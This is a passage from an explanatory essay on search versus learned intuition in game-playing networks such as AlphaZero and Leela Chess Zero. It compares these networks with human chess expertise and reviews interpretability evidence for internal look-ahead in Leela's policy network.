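The simplest result to record is the move that the search chose. Anthony and colleagues record how often the search visited each move instead. If *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of visits to move *a* in position *s*, and *n*(*s*) is the total, the loss for one position is

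$$L=-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where π is the network's probability for the move. Take the small tree in which Black has a strong reply to White's move A, and suppose the network starts with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A search of 100 simulations soon finds the strong reply and spends, say, 80 of its visits on B. The target becomes 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The network's loss is 0.84, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the network output exactly those targets. After enough similar examples, the network prefers B at once. The next search can then spend most of its simulations on B from the start and examine that branch more deeply.

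Anthony and colleagues compared a network trained on visit counts with one trained only on the chosen moves. They used Hex, where players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. After training on 100,000 searched positions, each network failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time. But the one trained on visit counts was 50 Elo points stronger, presumably because more of its errors came in positions where the choice mattered little.

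Training on another 300,000 positions added 120 points. The network then won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned from, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. Chance could explain a margin that small, so in this case the network played about as well with one forward pass per move as the search did.

However, it was a weak search, which judged positions mainly by playing random moves to the end of the game. With the network guiding it, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. Doubling the simulations instead raised its win rate to only 56%. In Elo terms, the network added about 600 points to the search, and doubling the simulations added about 40. The network alone was roughly level with the unguided search it had learned from, so adding search to the network must also have gained about 600 points, assuming that results carry over from one opponent to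 another.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used the same cycle to train AlphaGo Zero, the first version of AlphaGo to learn without human games. A single network outputs move probabilities *p* and a value *v*. Its loss combines two targets:

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here π is the distribution over moves the search produced from its visit counts, and *z* is the final result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The policy therefore learns from the search, and the value learns from the results of games in which the search chose every move.

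The cycle stops improving the network when search can no longer find better moves than the network does on its own. In a small enough game, this can happen because the network already plays perfectly. It has not happened yet in chess or Go, so a strong self-play network normally plays even better with search.

### The same networks with search removed

Ruoss and colleagues entered three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in their tournament between programs: one using the policy alone, one using the value of the position after each legal move, and one using Monte Carlo tree search with 400 simulations. Each entry below gives the tournament rating, then the share of puzzles solved.

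| Program | Policy only | Value after each legal move | 400 simulations | Expected score, policy against search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) | about 2% |
| Leela, network T82 | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) | about 4% |

The last column applies the Elo formula to gaps of 693 and 566 points. AlphaZero's policy network would score about two points in a hundred games against the full program, although both use the same weights. Looking one move ahead recovers 215 of the Elo points AlphaZero loses without search and 126 of those Leela loses. Most of the benefit of search comes from examining the opponent's replies and the moves that follow.

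Puzzle scores understate how much playing strength is lost without search. Leela's value player solves slightly more puzzles than AlphaZero with search, yet its tournament rating is 52 points lower. It misses only about 4% of the puzzles, but its rating is 440 points below Leela's with search. A puzzle requires a few correct moves from one position, whereas a game may require fifty or more, and a single bad move can lose it.

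Search did not always take longer, either. Leela took 116 milliseconds per move with 400 simulations, while the value player took 117 because it evaluated the positions after each legal move one at a time. The policy player took only 4 milliseconds, so it has a clear advantage where speed matters more than strength.

These comparisons isolate search better than a comparison between different engines would, but they probably overstate its benefit somewhat. The makers of such programs design and train their networks to work with a search, and Ruoss and colleagues note that the resulting value estimates may not be the best for playing without one. On the other hand, 400 simulations is a small search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the original AlphaZero paper, reports a speed in chess of 80,000 positions per second, so 400 would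 have taken a two-hundredth of a second.

The gap widens with more time. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and its raw network 3,055. Under the Elo formula, the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games, though no formula is reliable for a gap that large. The raw network was still a strong Go player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors.

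Search also helps a policy that was trained without a searching teacher. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a neural policy on 13 by 13 Hex. The policy was trained with PPO, a standard method that learns from the results of games. With search added, it won between 81.1% and 99.6% of games against the same policy without search. Search also improved a symbolic heuristic, which beat the neural policy in every game, both when neither used search and when both did.

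### Better first guesses

The Leela network in the table is probably a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, with 768 filters and 15 blocks. Their label may come from the project's download page, Lc0's *Best Networks*, which lists the network under columns headed "Filters" and "Blocks". But its full name there is T82-768x15x24h, and the "24h" appears to stand for 24 attention heads, which the older convolutional networks would not have. The dimensions also match those of BT3, one of Leela's known transformers. Comparisons of the two architectures based on this table may therefore be unreliable.

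Ratings of a network that really is convolutional support the same conclusion. *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, compares an older Leela network with the 191-million-parameter transformer the project later adopted. Its tournament fixes the rating of DeepMind's largest transformer at 2299, the same anchor Ruoss and colleagues used.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles | Operations per move |
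|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional Leela, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Convolutional Leela, value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Leela transformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela transformer, value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

The transformer's policy is 278 Elo points stronger than the convolutional one and needs about 40% less computation. In each layer of a convolutional network, a square exchanges information only with its neighbours. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out that information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven layers to reach a1, at the opposite corner, but only one in a transformer. Leela's developers also added a component that compresses the whole position into a short vector and uses it to adjust how strongly each pair of squares interacts. In small networks, this gained 83 Elo points over labelling each square with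 its location.

The training data came from a Leela network that searched 600 positions per move. In preliminary experiments, transformers trained on games played by convolutional networks became almost as strong as those trained on games played by other transformers. *Chessformer* concludes that the strength of the search matters far more than the kind of network it uses, which suggests that a model trained on these games learns mainly what the search found.

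Networks' first guesses have improved a lot compared with what a small search adds. The new transformer is rated 2374 with its policy alone and 2466 when it looks one move ahead, about the same as AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations. The comparison is approximate because the ratings come from different tournaments and have margins of up to about 40 points.

The new network also improves play with search, but by less. *Chessformer* reports 2,000 games at three time limits in which replacing the convolutional network added over 100 Elo points to the full engine. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17. Leela won several online tournaments with the new network and beat Stockfish in the final of one.

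The drop from 278 points to just over 100 may have happened because search already corrected many of the older network's mistakes, so better intuition had less to add. Another possible explanation is that strong engines draw many of their games, which shrinks rating differences. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

In some positions, trained judgement is better than a huge search. Monroe and Chalmers give an example from a game between Leela and Stockfish, in which Leela reached a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Their network gives the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and puts the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated the attacker's advantage as equivalent to seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than a hundred moves. In a fortress, the attacker still has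 the extra material at the end of every line, so a search that gives weight to that material will keep finding an advantage. The network can learn from finished games that such positions tend to be drawn.

Monroe and Chalmers chose this position to illustrate the network's style, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does show that more search doesn't always correct a wrong evaluation.

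### How much training replaces how much search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of trained intuition can replace in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. He rated the snapshots by having them play each other, and anchored the ratings to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. His best networks matched MoHex.

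Every network trained with a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the size of the search at play time from 1 to 512 positions and compared combinations that reached the same strength. On the 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much search. If *C* is training compute and *s* is search per move, this means that at a fixed strength

$$s\propto C^{-1.18}$$

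because 10 to the power 1.18 is about 15. A player that needed 225 positions per move would need 15 after ten times the training, and only one after a hundred times. A search of one position is just a forward pass, so the exchange continues all the way to play without search.

Training a network more so that it can search less saves computation only if the network plays enough moves afterward. According to *Chessformer*, generating the games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's training. Suppose that it takes all of it, and that the program searches as much per move in later play as it did in training. Ten times the training then adds the computation of nine training runs and removes fourteen-fifteenths of the search from each later move. The savings equal the added computation after about ten times as many moves as the original training run contained. A public chess engine might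 play that many, but a program built for one match would not.

Jones had expected search at play time to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and was surprised that one substituted for the other so easily. He suggests the key to understanding this result is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play over the whole distribution of positions.

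Hex on a 9-by-9 board is a favourable case for replacing search with training. Jones could train a network to near-perfect play in under three hours on one graphics card, and perfect players gain nothing from search. No chess or Go network is near perfect play. The training compute in his measurements also includes the searches that produced the data, so the extra training partly replaces search during play with search during training. His result does not show that training without any search would be equally effective.

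The fifteen-for-ten rate has had less follow-up than the finding that strength rises predictably with training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites Jones for the trade between training and search, and describes work by Neumann and Gros that found similar growth in strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Applying the rate to chess would be a guess, but the chess ratings do give a rough idea of how much strength search adds. Going from 1 simulation to 400 is about 8.6 doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 80 points for AlphaZero and 65 for Leela.

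### Recognition and calculation in people

Anthony and colleagues named their method after the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. They suggest that chess players use intuition to choose which lines to study, and that this study improves their intuition. Psychologists had been trying for decades to separate these two abilities in chess players.

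Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, asked a master, a good club player and a beginner to look at chess positions for five seconds and then rebuild them from memory. In positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. The master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged randomly. Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*. They used pauses of more than two seconds during rebuilding to mark the boundaries between chunks.

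This study established that experts store patterns, though it tested only three people, and later work found that masters remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do. The study did not establish that experts use these patterns to choose moves. Remembering a position and knowing what to play in it are separate tasks, and a player could use the patterns mainly to keep track of positions while calculating.

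In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving*, Gobet and Simon (1996) analysed exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had only a fraction of his usual time for each move, yet he performed only about 100 points below his tournament rating. They concluded that recognition plays the predominant part in high-level chess.

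A loss of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 36% against one's normal self, compared with 2% and 4% for AlphaZero and Leela without search. But Kasparov could still calculate, though with less time, while the networks had no search at all. With six opponents, he had perhaps a sixth of his usual time, or about two and a half halvings. If each halving weakened him as much as it weakened the two chess programs on average, he would have lost between 170 and 210 points. The true effect on a person may be quite different, but this estimate suggests that a player could lose only 100 points even if recognition did not account for nearly all of his strength. A player who calculates a great deal could limit the loss to that amount by calculating faster or choosing lines more carefully.

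Chabris and Hearst (2003) challenged the conclusion in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*. They used a chess program to find blunders in hundreds of games that the same 23 grandmasters played at different speeds. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in rapid games than in slow ones, and the blunders were larger. In rapid games played blindfold, without seeing the board, they did about as well as in ordinary rapid games. Chabris and Hearst took these results to mean that the ability to visualize positions matters too, and that time to think ahead is important even for the best players. Counting blunders is a more direct test than a rating from a few exhibitions, which can depend on the choice of opponents and their preparation.

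The strongest figure in favour of fast processes comes from *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004), which compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments. Players had five minutes for a whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

That figure measures only differences between players, so it would be the same if slow play made every player 500 points stronger. Similarly, in the tournament between the programs, Leela was stronger than AlphaZero both on policy alone and with search, yet search added more than 500 points to each. A high correlation also does not show that the shared ability is recognition, because people who calculate well at slow speeds may also calculate well in blitz.

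In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) measured the gain for individual players, which is closer to switching on a program's search. Players thought aloud about tactical problems, and a chess program rated the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose. Experts started with better moves than weaker players did, but both groups improved significantly with deliberation, on easy and hard problems alike. The study may understate the benefit, because players may have calculated silently before mentioning a move. However, it used problems with a clear best move, where calculation is especially useful.

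Unlike these studies, *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far ahead people look. It uses a simpler game in which players try to get four in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The researchers fitted a model that evaluates simple features, such as three pieces in a line, and searches the more promising continuations. The model also predicted response times and eye movements, which is evidence that it captures more than players' choice of moves. Stronger players planned more deeply, in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. They also remembered features of the board more accurately. In this game, at least, recognition and search improved together with expertise, much as they do in expert iteration.

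After an enormous amount of training, networks gain very little from search when predicting the moves people play in blitz. Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer*, predicts human moves in Lichess blitz games from the position, the players' ratings and the last few positions. It correctly predicts 57.1% of moves without search. An earlier system, Allie, reached 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. The players may still have been calculating, because a network can learn which move people usually arrive at without repeating the steps that led them there, just as DeepMind's transformer learned many of Stockfish's choices.

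Both the programs and the people therefore have a strong first impression that further calculation improves. They differ in that a researcher can limit a network to one forward pass, but nobody can prevent a grandmaster from doing any calculation. Even blitz players have a few seconds per move, which they can use to check the moves that worry them. The human studies therefore measure the benefit of more search, while the network experiments measure the benefit of any search over none.

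Networks and people also learn some skills in a different order. In Go, a *ladder* is a series of forced moves that can run diagonally across the whole board, and a stone far away can decide whether it works. Human beginners learn ladders early. To the surprise of Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, after learning many subtler ideas. This is probably because a person can follow a ladder one simple step at a time, while a network has to judge the whole sequence from the first position. Its search probably also wastes effort on other moves until the network learns which ones are forced.

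## Signs of look-ahead inside a chess network

Like ladders in Go, chess puzzles require a network to judge a sequence of moves from its first position. In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White is to move and Black's king is in the corner on h8. The winning move puts a knight on g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along the file the pawn has just left.

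Leela's policy network gives the knight move a probability of at least 50% without any search. If it does so by looking ahead, its computation must involve the rook's later move to h4.

### What would count as evidence

Pattern recognition could also produce the knight move, so evidence of look-ahead has to come from the *activations*, the numbers each layer computes for a given position. The activations would have to represent the rook move to h4, and changing that representation would have to make the knight move less probable.

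Both findings are needed as evidence of look-ahead. A network might compute the rook move and then not use it. Damage to almost any part of a network also makes its output worse, so damage to the part that supposedly represents the future move has to worsen it much more than similar damage elsewhere.

Jenner and colleagues examined T82, the same network that played in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. They confirm that it is a transformer, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a *token*, which in a language model represents a word or part of a word, so every layer computes a separate list of 768 numbers for each square.

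At the end of the network, the score of a move depends only on the lists for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (its *target square*). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store information about future moves in the same way. For the knight sacrifice, information about the rook move would then be on d4 or h4. They found the important information mostly on target squares, and they do not know why.

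They also had to retrain the network slightly, because it normally receives the last eight positions of the game and an altered puzzle would have needed an invented history. After retraining, it needed only the current position and played as well as before.

### Choosing puzzles that need calculation

Most positions are a poor place to look for look-ahead, because a general sense of good moves is enough to play them well. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

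- Little Demon 2 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. In a LessWrong post on the project, Jenner writes that early experiments on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because many of those puzzles were easy to solve by pattern matching.

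The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, from 47% to 83%. Most of these first moves are sacrifices, like the knight on g6.

### Replacing the activations of one square

The first test, *activation patching*, uses the original puzzle and a slightly altered version in which the solution no longer works. The researchers run the network on the altered position and save its activations. Then they run it on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the network now gives the correct move a much lower probability, the replaced activations held information that the output depended on.

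If the alteration made the knight move bad for an obvious reason, such as a new pawn attacking g6, the test would reveal nothing about later moves. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred alterations of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the solution to below 10% but hardly affected Little Demon 2's, then picked the one that changed the weaker network's output least.

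In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and the black king, so anything standing there blocks the rook's check. This counts against the knight sacrifice only because the rook is supposed to give that check two moves later.

The researchers measure the effect as a fall in the *log odds* of the correct move. If *p* is its probability, then

$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

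A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and a fall of 1.88 from there leaves 13%.

In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, as expected, since the network computes the knight move's final score partly from that square. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, although no piece lands there until the third move.

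The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues set aside the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, then picked the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching those squares lowers the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. This is a strict comparison, because those squares were chosen after their effects were known.

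The average does not show how often the network would have played a different move. A fall of 1.88 in log odds from 90% still leaves 58%, so the network would still move the knight to g6. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. He could find a plausible explanation for many of these puzzles one by one, but conceded that this perhaps should not convince readers.

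### Cutting the connection between two squares

If h4 holds information about the rook move, the network has to move it to g6 before using it to score the knight move. In a transformer, *attention heads* do this. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information the first square receives from the second. Each head has 4,096 of these weights, and the network has 360 heads.

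When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, that is the connection from h4 to g6. The researchers describe it as moving information "backward in time".

The researchers tested this by *ablation*, which means setting part of a network to zero. Removing that single weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head's location also fits the patching results, since the third move's square loses its importance at about the same layer.

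So one number out of about 1.5 million can determine whether the network finds a sacrifice. But only a little over a tenth of the puzzles reach the threshold, so most do not depend heavily on this connection. Either other parts of the network carry the same information, or the network solves those puzzles another way.

In another experiment, the researchers examined what the future move achieves. In some heads, the weights closely follow the way a particular piece moves. For knights, for example, a square exchanges information mainly with squares a knight's move away. By inspecting random positions, they identified 22 heads like this for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

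A rook on h4 would attack along the h-file, and the rook heads could carry that information from h4 to the squares near the king. One test would be to remove every connection out of h4 in the rook heads except the one back to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the move to h4, but it could not use those heads to represent what the rook would do there.

Jenner and colleagues ran this ablation on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so the measurement did not include the knight puzzle used here to illustrate the procedure. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Removing the same connections in heads for other pieces, or the connections out of a random square, made little difference. This experiment affects far more puzzles than the one on L12H12, but it also removes many more weights. The heads probably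 have other functions too, such as tracking which squares the pieces attack now.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The ablations show that the square matters, but it could matter without representing a particular move. To check this, Jenner and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small model that tries to read a piece of information off another network's activations. Theirs has the same form as the calculation by which L12H12 sets its weights. If *h* with a subscript is the list of activations for a square, and *t*₁ is the target of the first move, the probability that the third move lands on square *y* is

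$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Training adjusts the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*, and the softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe receives g6 as the first target and should give its highest score to h4. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from.

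On puzzles held back from training, the probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The paper gives the 92% figure in some places for the whole third move and in another for its target square.

This control is important because the probe could have computed much of the answer itself. Its two matrices contain about 49,000 adjustable numbers, and it had fewer than 16,000 training puzzles. The low score on the random network shows that the probe can't compute the third move from just any encoding of the board. A harder control would be a trained network too weak to solve the puzzles. If a probe found the third move there as well, then the fact that Leela represents the move would do little to explain why it solves them.

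Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about how the network works. Subtracting the direction the probe uses often spoils the network's play, but so do random changes to the activations. The most convincing evidence would be that writing a different future move into the activations makes the network change its first move to suit it, but Jenner had no such result.

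The case for look-ahead therefore depends on combining the tests. The probe identifies a specific future move but does not show that the network uses it. Patching and ablation show that the network uses some information on that move's square, though they don't directly show what that information is. The results fit together well because all three tests involve the same square.

### The fifth and seventh moves

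In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to later moves, including the fifth and seventh, which are the solver's third and fourth. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but the count includes the move about to be played.

Probes predict the fifth move less accurately than the third. Their accuracy on the seventh is low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz, who had about 2,200 puzzles with solutions that long, thinks the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can represent.

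How much a future square matters depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz labels puzzles by the squares where successive moves land, with a new digit for each new square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on a different square. The results for five-move puzzles that begin with a captured piece were as follows.

| Type | What happens on the last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
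|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures a second piece, and the solver moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The solver captures the piece the opponent has just moved | Barely any |

A future move matters most when it follows a sacrifice, whether that sacrifice is the first move or the third. L12H12 also seems to carry information from the square of the fifth move to that of the first. In 11223 puzzles, which contain two sacrifices in a row, Cruz expects L12H12 to draw mainly on the fifth move, not the third. This is some evidence that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances instead of a separate rule for each.

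However, the mechanism is used only in a narrow range of puzzles. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, especially those ending in checkmate, like the knight sacrifice. Another head, L12H17, appears to play a similar role in longer puzzles without a mate. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head has a strong effect.

Jenner and colleagues had found a similar limit. When they analyzed separately the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, nearly all the effects were weaker. For L12H12 the result was reversed, and removing the one special weight did less damage than removing the other 4,095. The average over all puzzles therefore mostly reflects sacrifices.

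### Solved puzzles and forced replies

All the main results come from puzzles that Leela solves. In the final version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues say this restriction was necessary because, when the network fails, it may be representing one of many wrong continuations, and they wouldn't know which to look for. The results therefore can't show how often look-ahead succeeds. The selection alone doesn't create the effects, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, obtained similar results on puzzles where the network's final choice is wrong.

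The comparison with Little Demon 2 removes puzzles that can be solved with very few patterns, but Leela is about 280 times larger and can store far more. A puzzle that is too hard for Little Demon 2 may therefore need only a rarer pattern rather than calculation.

The selection also limits what the results imply about ordinary games. Jenner writes that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. He told Filan he suspects, though the experiments do not test it, that some look-ahead always takes place but often has little influence, because simpler heuristics already give the right move.

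The opponent's reply plays a surprisingly small part in the results. In most of the puzzles, it lands on the same square as the first move, so patching can't separate their effects. In the rest, its square has no special importance. Cruz also finds no significant direct role for the second or fourth move in any type of puzzle, although probes can recover some information about both.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. The replies in these puzzles are usually obvious, and hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the solver's first move look worse. The second reason is persuasive in the knight puzzle, because a network that did not account for the pawn capture would have no reason to rate the knight move lower.

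In the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply is nearly forced and the solver's plan works, unlike in the small game tree from the opening section, where Black has a strong reply to the tempting move A. The puzzles can therefore show that the network represents its own follow-up, but not that it works out how a resourceful opponent would spoil a plan, which is a large part of what search does for a chess engine. The main experiments by Jenner and colleagues also leave open whether the network compares several lines.

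### Look-ahead or a familiar shape

The most detailed objection came from the LessWrong user p.b., who commented on Jenner's post that the network has learned multi-move patterns. In this account, it first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It then learns the exceptions, where the sacrifice fails because a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4.

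A network like this would also need to know whether h4 is available to the rook, so patching that square would damage its output in the same way. According to p.b., the methods in the paper cannot distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information. The explanations differ on whether the network could handle a combination it had never met. If the training data contained no game in which a bishop blocked this mate, a pattern learner would still sacrifice the knight. A player who looks ahead would see that the bishop could block after the rook move, and would not make the sacrifice.

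Jenner answered that the difference is a matter of degree. A network could learn the pattern only for these exact squares, for their mirror image as well, or for any capture on g6 by any piece. With enough such steps, a narrow pattern becomes a general procedure. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that the attention heads, at least, perform the same function across a wide range of positions.

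The probe supports him to some extent, because it applies the same two matrices to every square and still finds the third move in most of the puzzles. Whatever patterns the network has learned, it seems to record their next step in a common format. Cruz's finding that sacrifices have similar effects at different points in the sequence is also evidence against the network having learned a large set of unrelated patterns. But Cruz says the results can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

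Both sides accept that the network contains general components that compute which squares a piece can reach. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* later identified components of this kind in BT4, including one that responds to the squares a bishop can move to. The two sides disagree about whether the network can combine such components correctly in a new situation. Internal look-ahead, as defined in the opening section, does not require that ability, so the evidence for look-ahead in sacrifices is good whichever side is right, though that evidence doesn't establish a general ability to calculate.

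p.b. then tried to test the matter with a different kind of puzzle, in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The idea was to compare the move that Leela's policy prefers with the result its value output predicts. If the network chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, it should also be confident of winning. If it is guessing from the look of the position, it may choose the right move and still expect a poor result.

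The test used chess compositions, which people invent to be surprising and often look nothing like positions from games. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German composition society, p.b. kept the 1,895 that followed normal rules and had exactly one winning move. Leela's policy chose that move in just over half of them.

The other results were as follows:

- Longer mates were not harder for the network. It solved them somewhat more often than shorter ones.
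- In the mates it solved, it gave White a winning probability of about 40%, whatever the length. In those it failed, the figure was about 30%.
- When White had much less material than Black, the predicted winning probability fell almost to zero, even in problems where the policy had chosen the winning move.

A person who finds a forced mate stops caring about material, so the last result looks a lot like guessing. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot explain a substantial part of the network's success at puzzles, but acknowledged that the data also fit a mix of guessing and occasional look-ahead.

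Cruz's results weaken the argument from length. These problems count only White's moves, so a mate in four takes seven moves by both sides, about the limit of the signal that Cruz could detect. Look-ahead of that kind would not help with a mate in eight, and there is no reason to expect a mate in five to be easier. The low confidence on short mates is harder to explain. A mate in two takes three moves, the distance at which Jenner and colleagues report their strongest evidence, yet the network's confidence in winning was no higher there than in the longer problems.

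Jenner replied that the compositions were probably too hard. He suspected that in many of them Leela chose the right first move only because it happened to look natural. His own filter was meant to exclude such cases, since a move that Little Demon 2 gives a low probability is harder to find by luck. p.b. had thought of filtering the same way but expected critics to say that the puzzles had been picked to make networks fail.

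Evidence from the Lichess puzzles supports Jenner's view that the two sets differ. In an appendix to the final paper, Jenner and colleagues repeat their interventions but measure the predicted probability of winning instead of the probability of the correct move. The results are broadly similar, and patching the third move's square lowers the predicted probability of winning. On those puzzles, at least, the evaluation depends on the future move. The two experiments are compatible if the network looks ahead in positions similar to those in its training games and mostly guesses in strange ones. In that case, p.b. would be right about how far the ability generalizes.

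By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed more about how to describe Leela than about Leela itself. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of the network's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He still objected to using such unusual problems to rule out a larger role for look-ahead.

p.b. suggested one more experiment: retrain Leela on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly to the new goal, while patterns learned from normal chess would be of little use. Jenner expected that Leela would indeed learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search. Even a positive result would therefore not have settled the question for him.

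## Whether the network compares lines, and why it drops correct moves

Internal search requires the network to compare different lines as well as follow them. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single clear solution, so their evidence mostly concerns look-ahead along one line.

### Puzzles with two workable lines

Cruz went through about 4 million Lichess puzzles to find positions in which Leela's policy network is undecided between two lines. The main conditions were:

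- The network gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either move, it gives at least 70% to one particular reply, and then at least 70% to one particular follow-up.
- One of the lines is the puzzle's solution, and that solution does not end in checkmate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Only 609 puzzles qualified, about one in 6,700.

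Cruz patched one square at a time for the two lines, X and Y, as in the earlier experiments. Patching the square where Y's first move lands makes the network more likely to play X, and patching the square where Y's third move lands often does too. The same holds with X and Y swapped. L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's, appears to do this separately for each line, with little information passing between the lines.

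These results suggest that one forward pass can represent the follow-ups of two different lines, and that both affect the choice. They do not show that the network weighs one line against the other. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that makes Y less likely makes X more likely. If *z* is the raw score that the network computes for a move, then

$$\text{log odds}(X)=z_X-\ln\sum_{m\neq X}e^{z_m}$$

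Suppose X and Y each have a probability of 45% and the other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers Y's raw score by 1 and leaves X's unchanged, X's probability rises to 63%, even though the network could have scored each line without using information about the other.

Comparing X with an unrelated third move would be more informative, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on their own two scores. If patching Y's follow-up changed that ratio, the contents of line Y would be affecting how the network scores at least one of those two moves.

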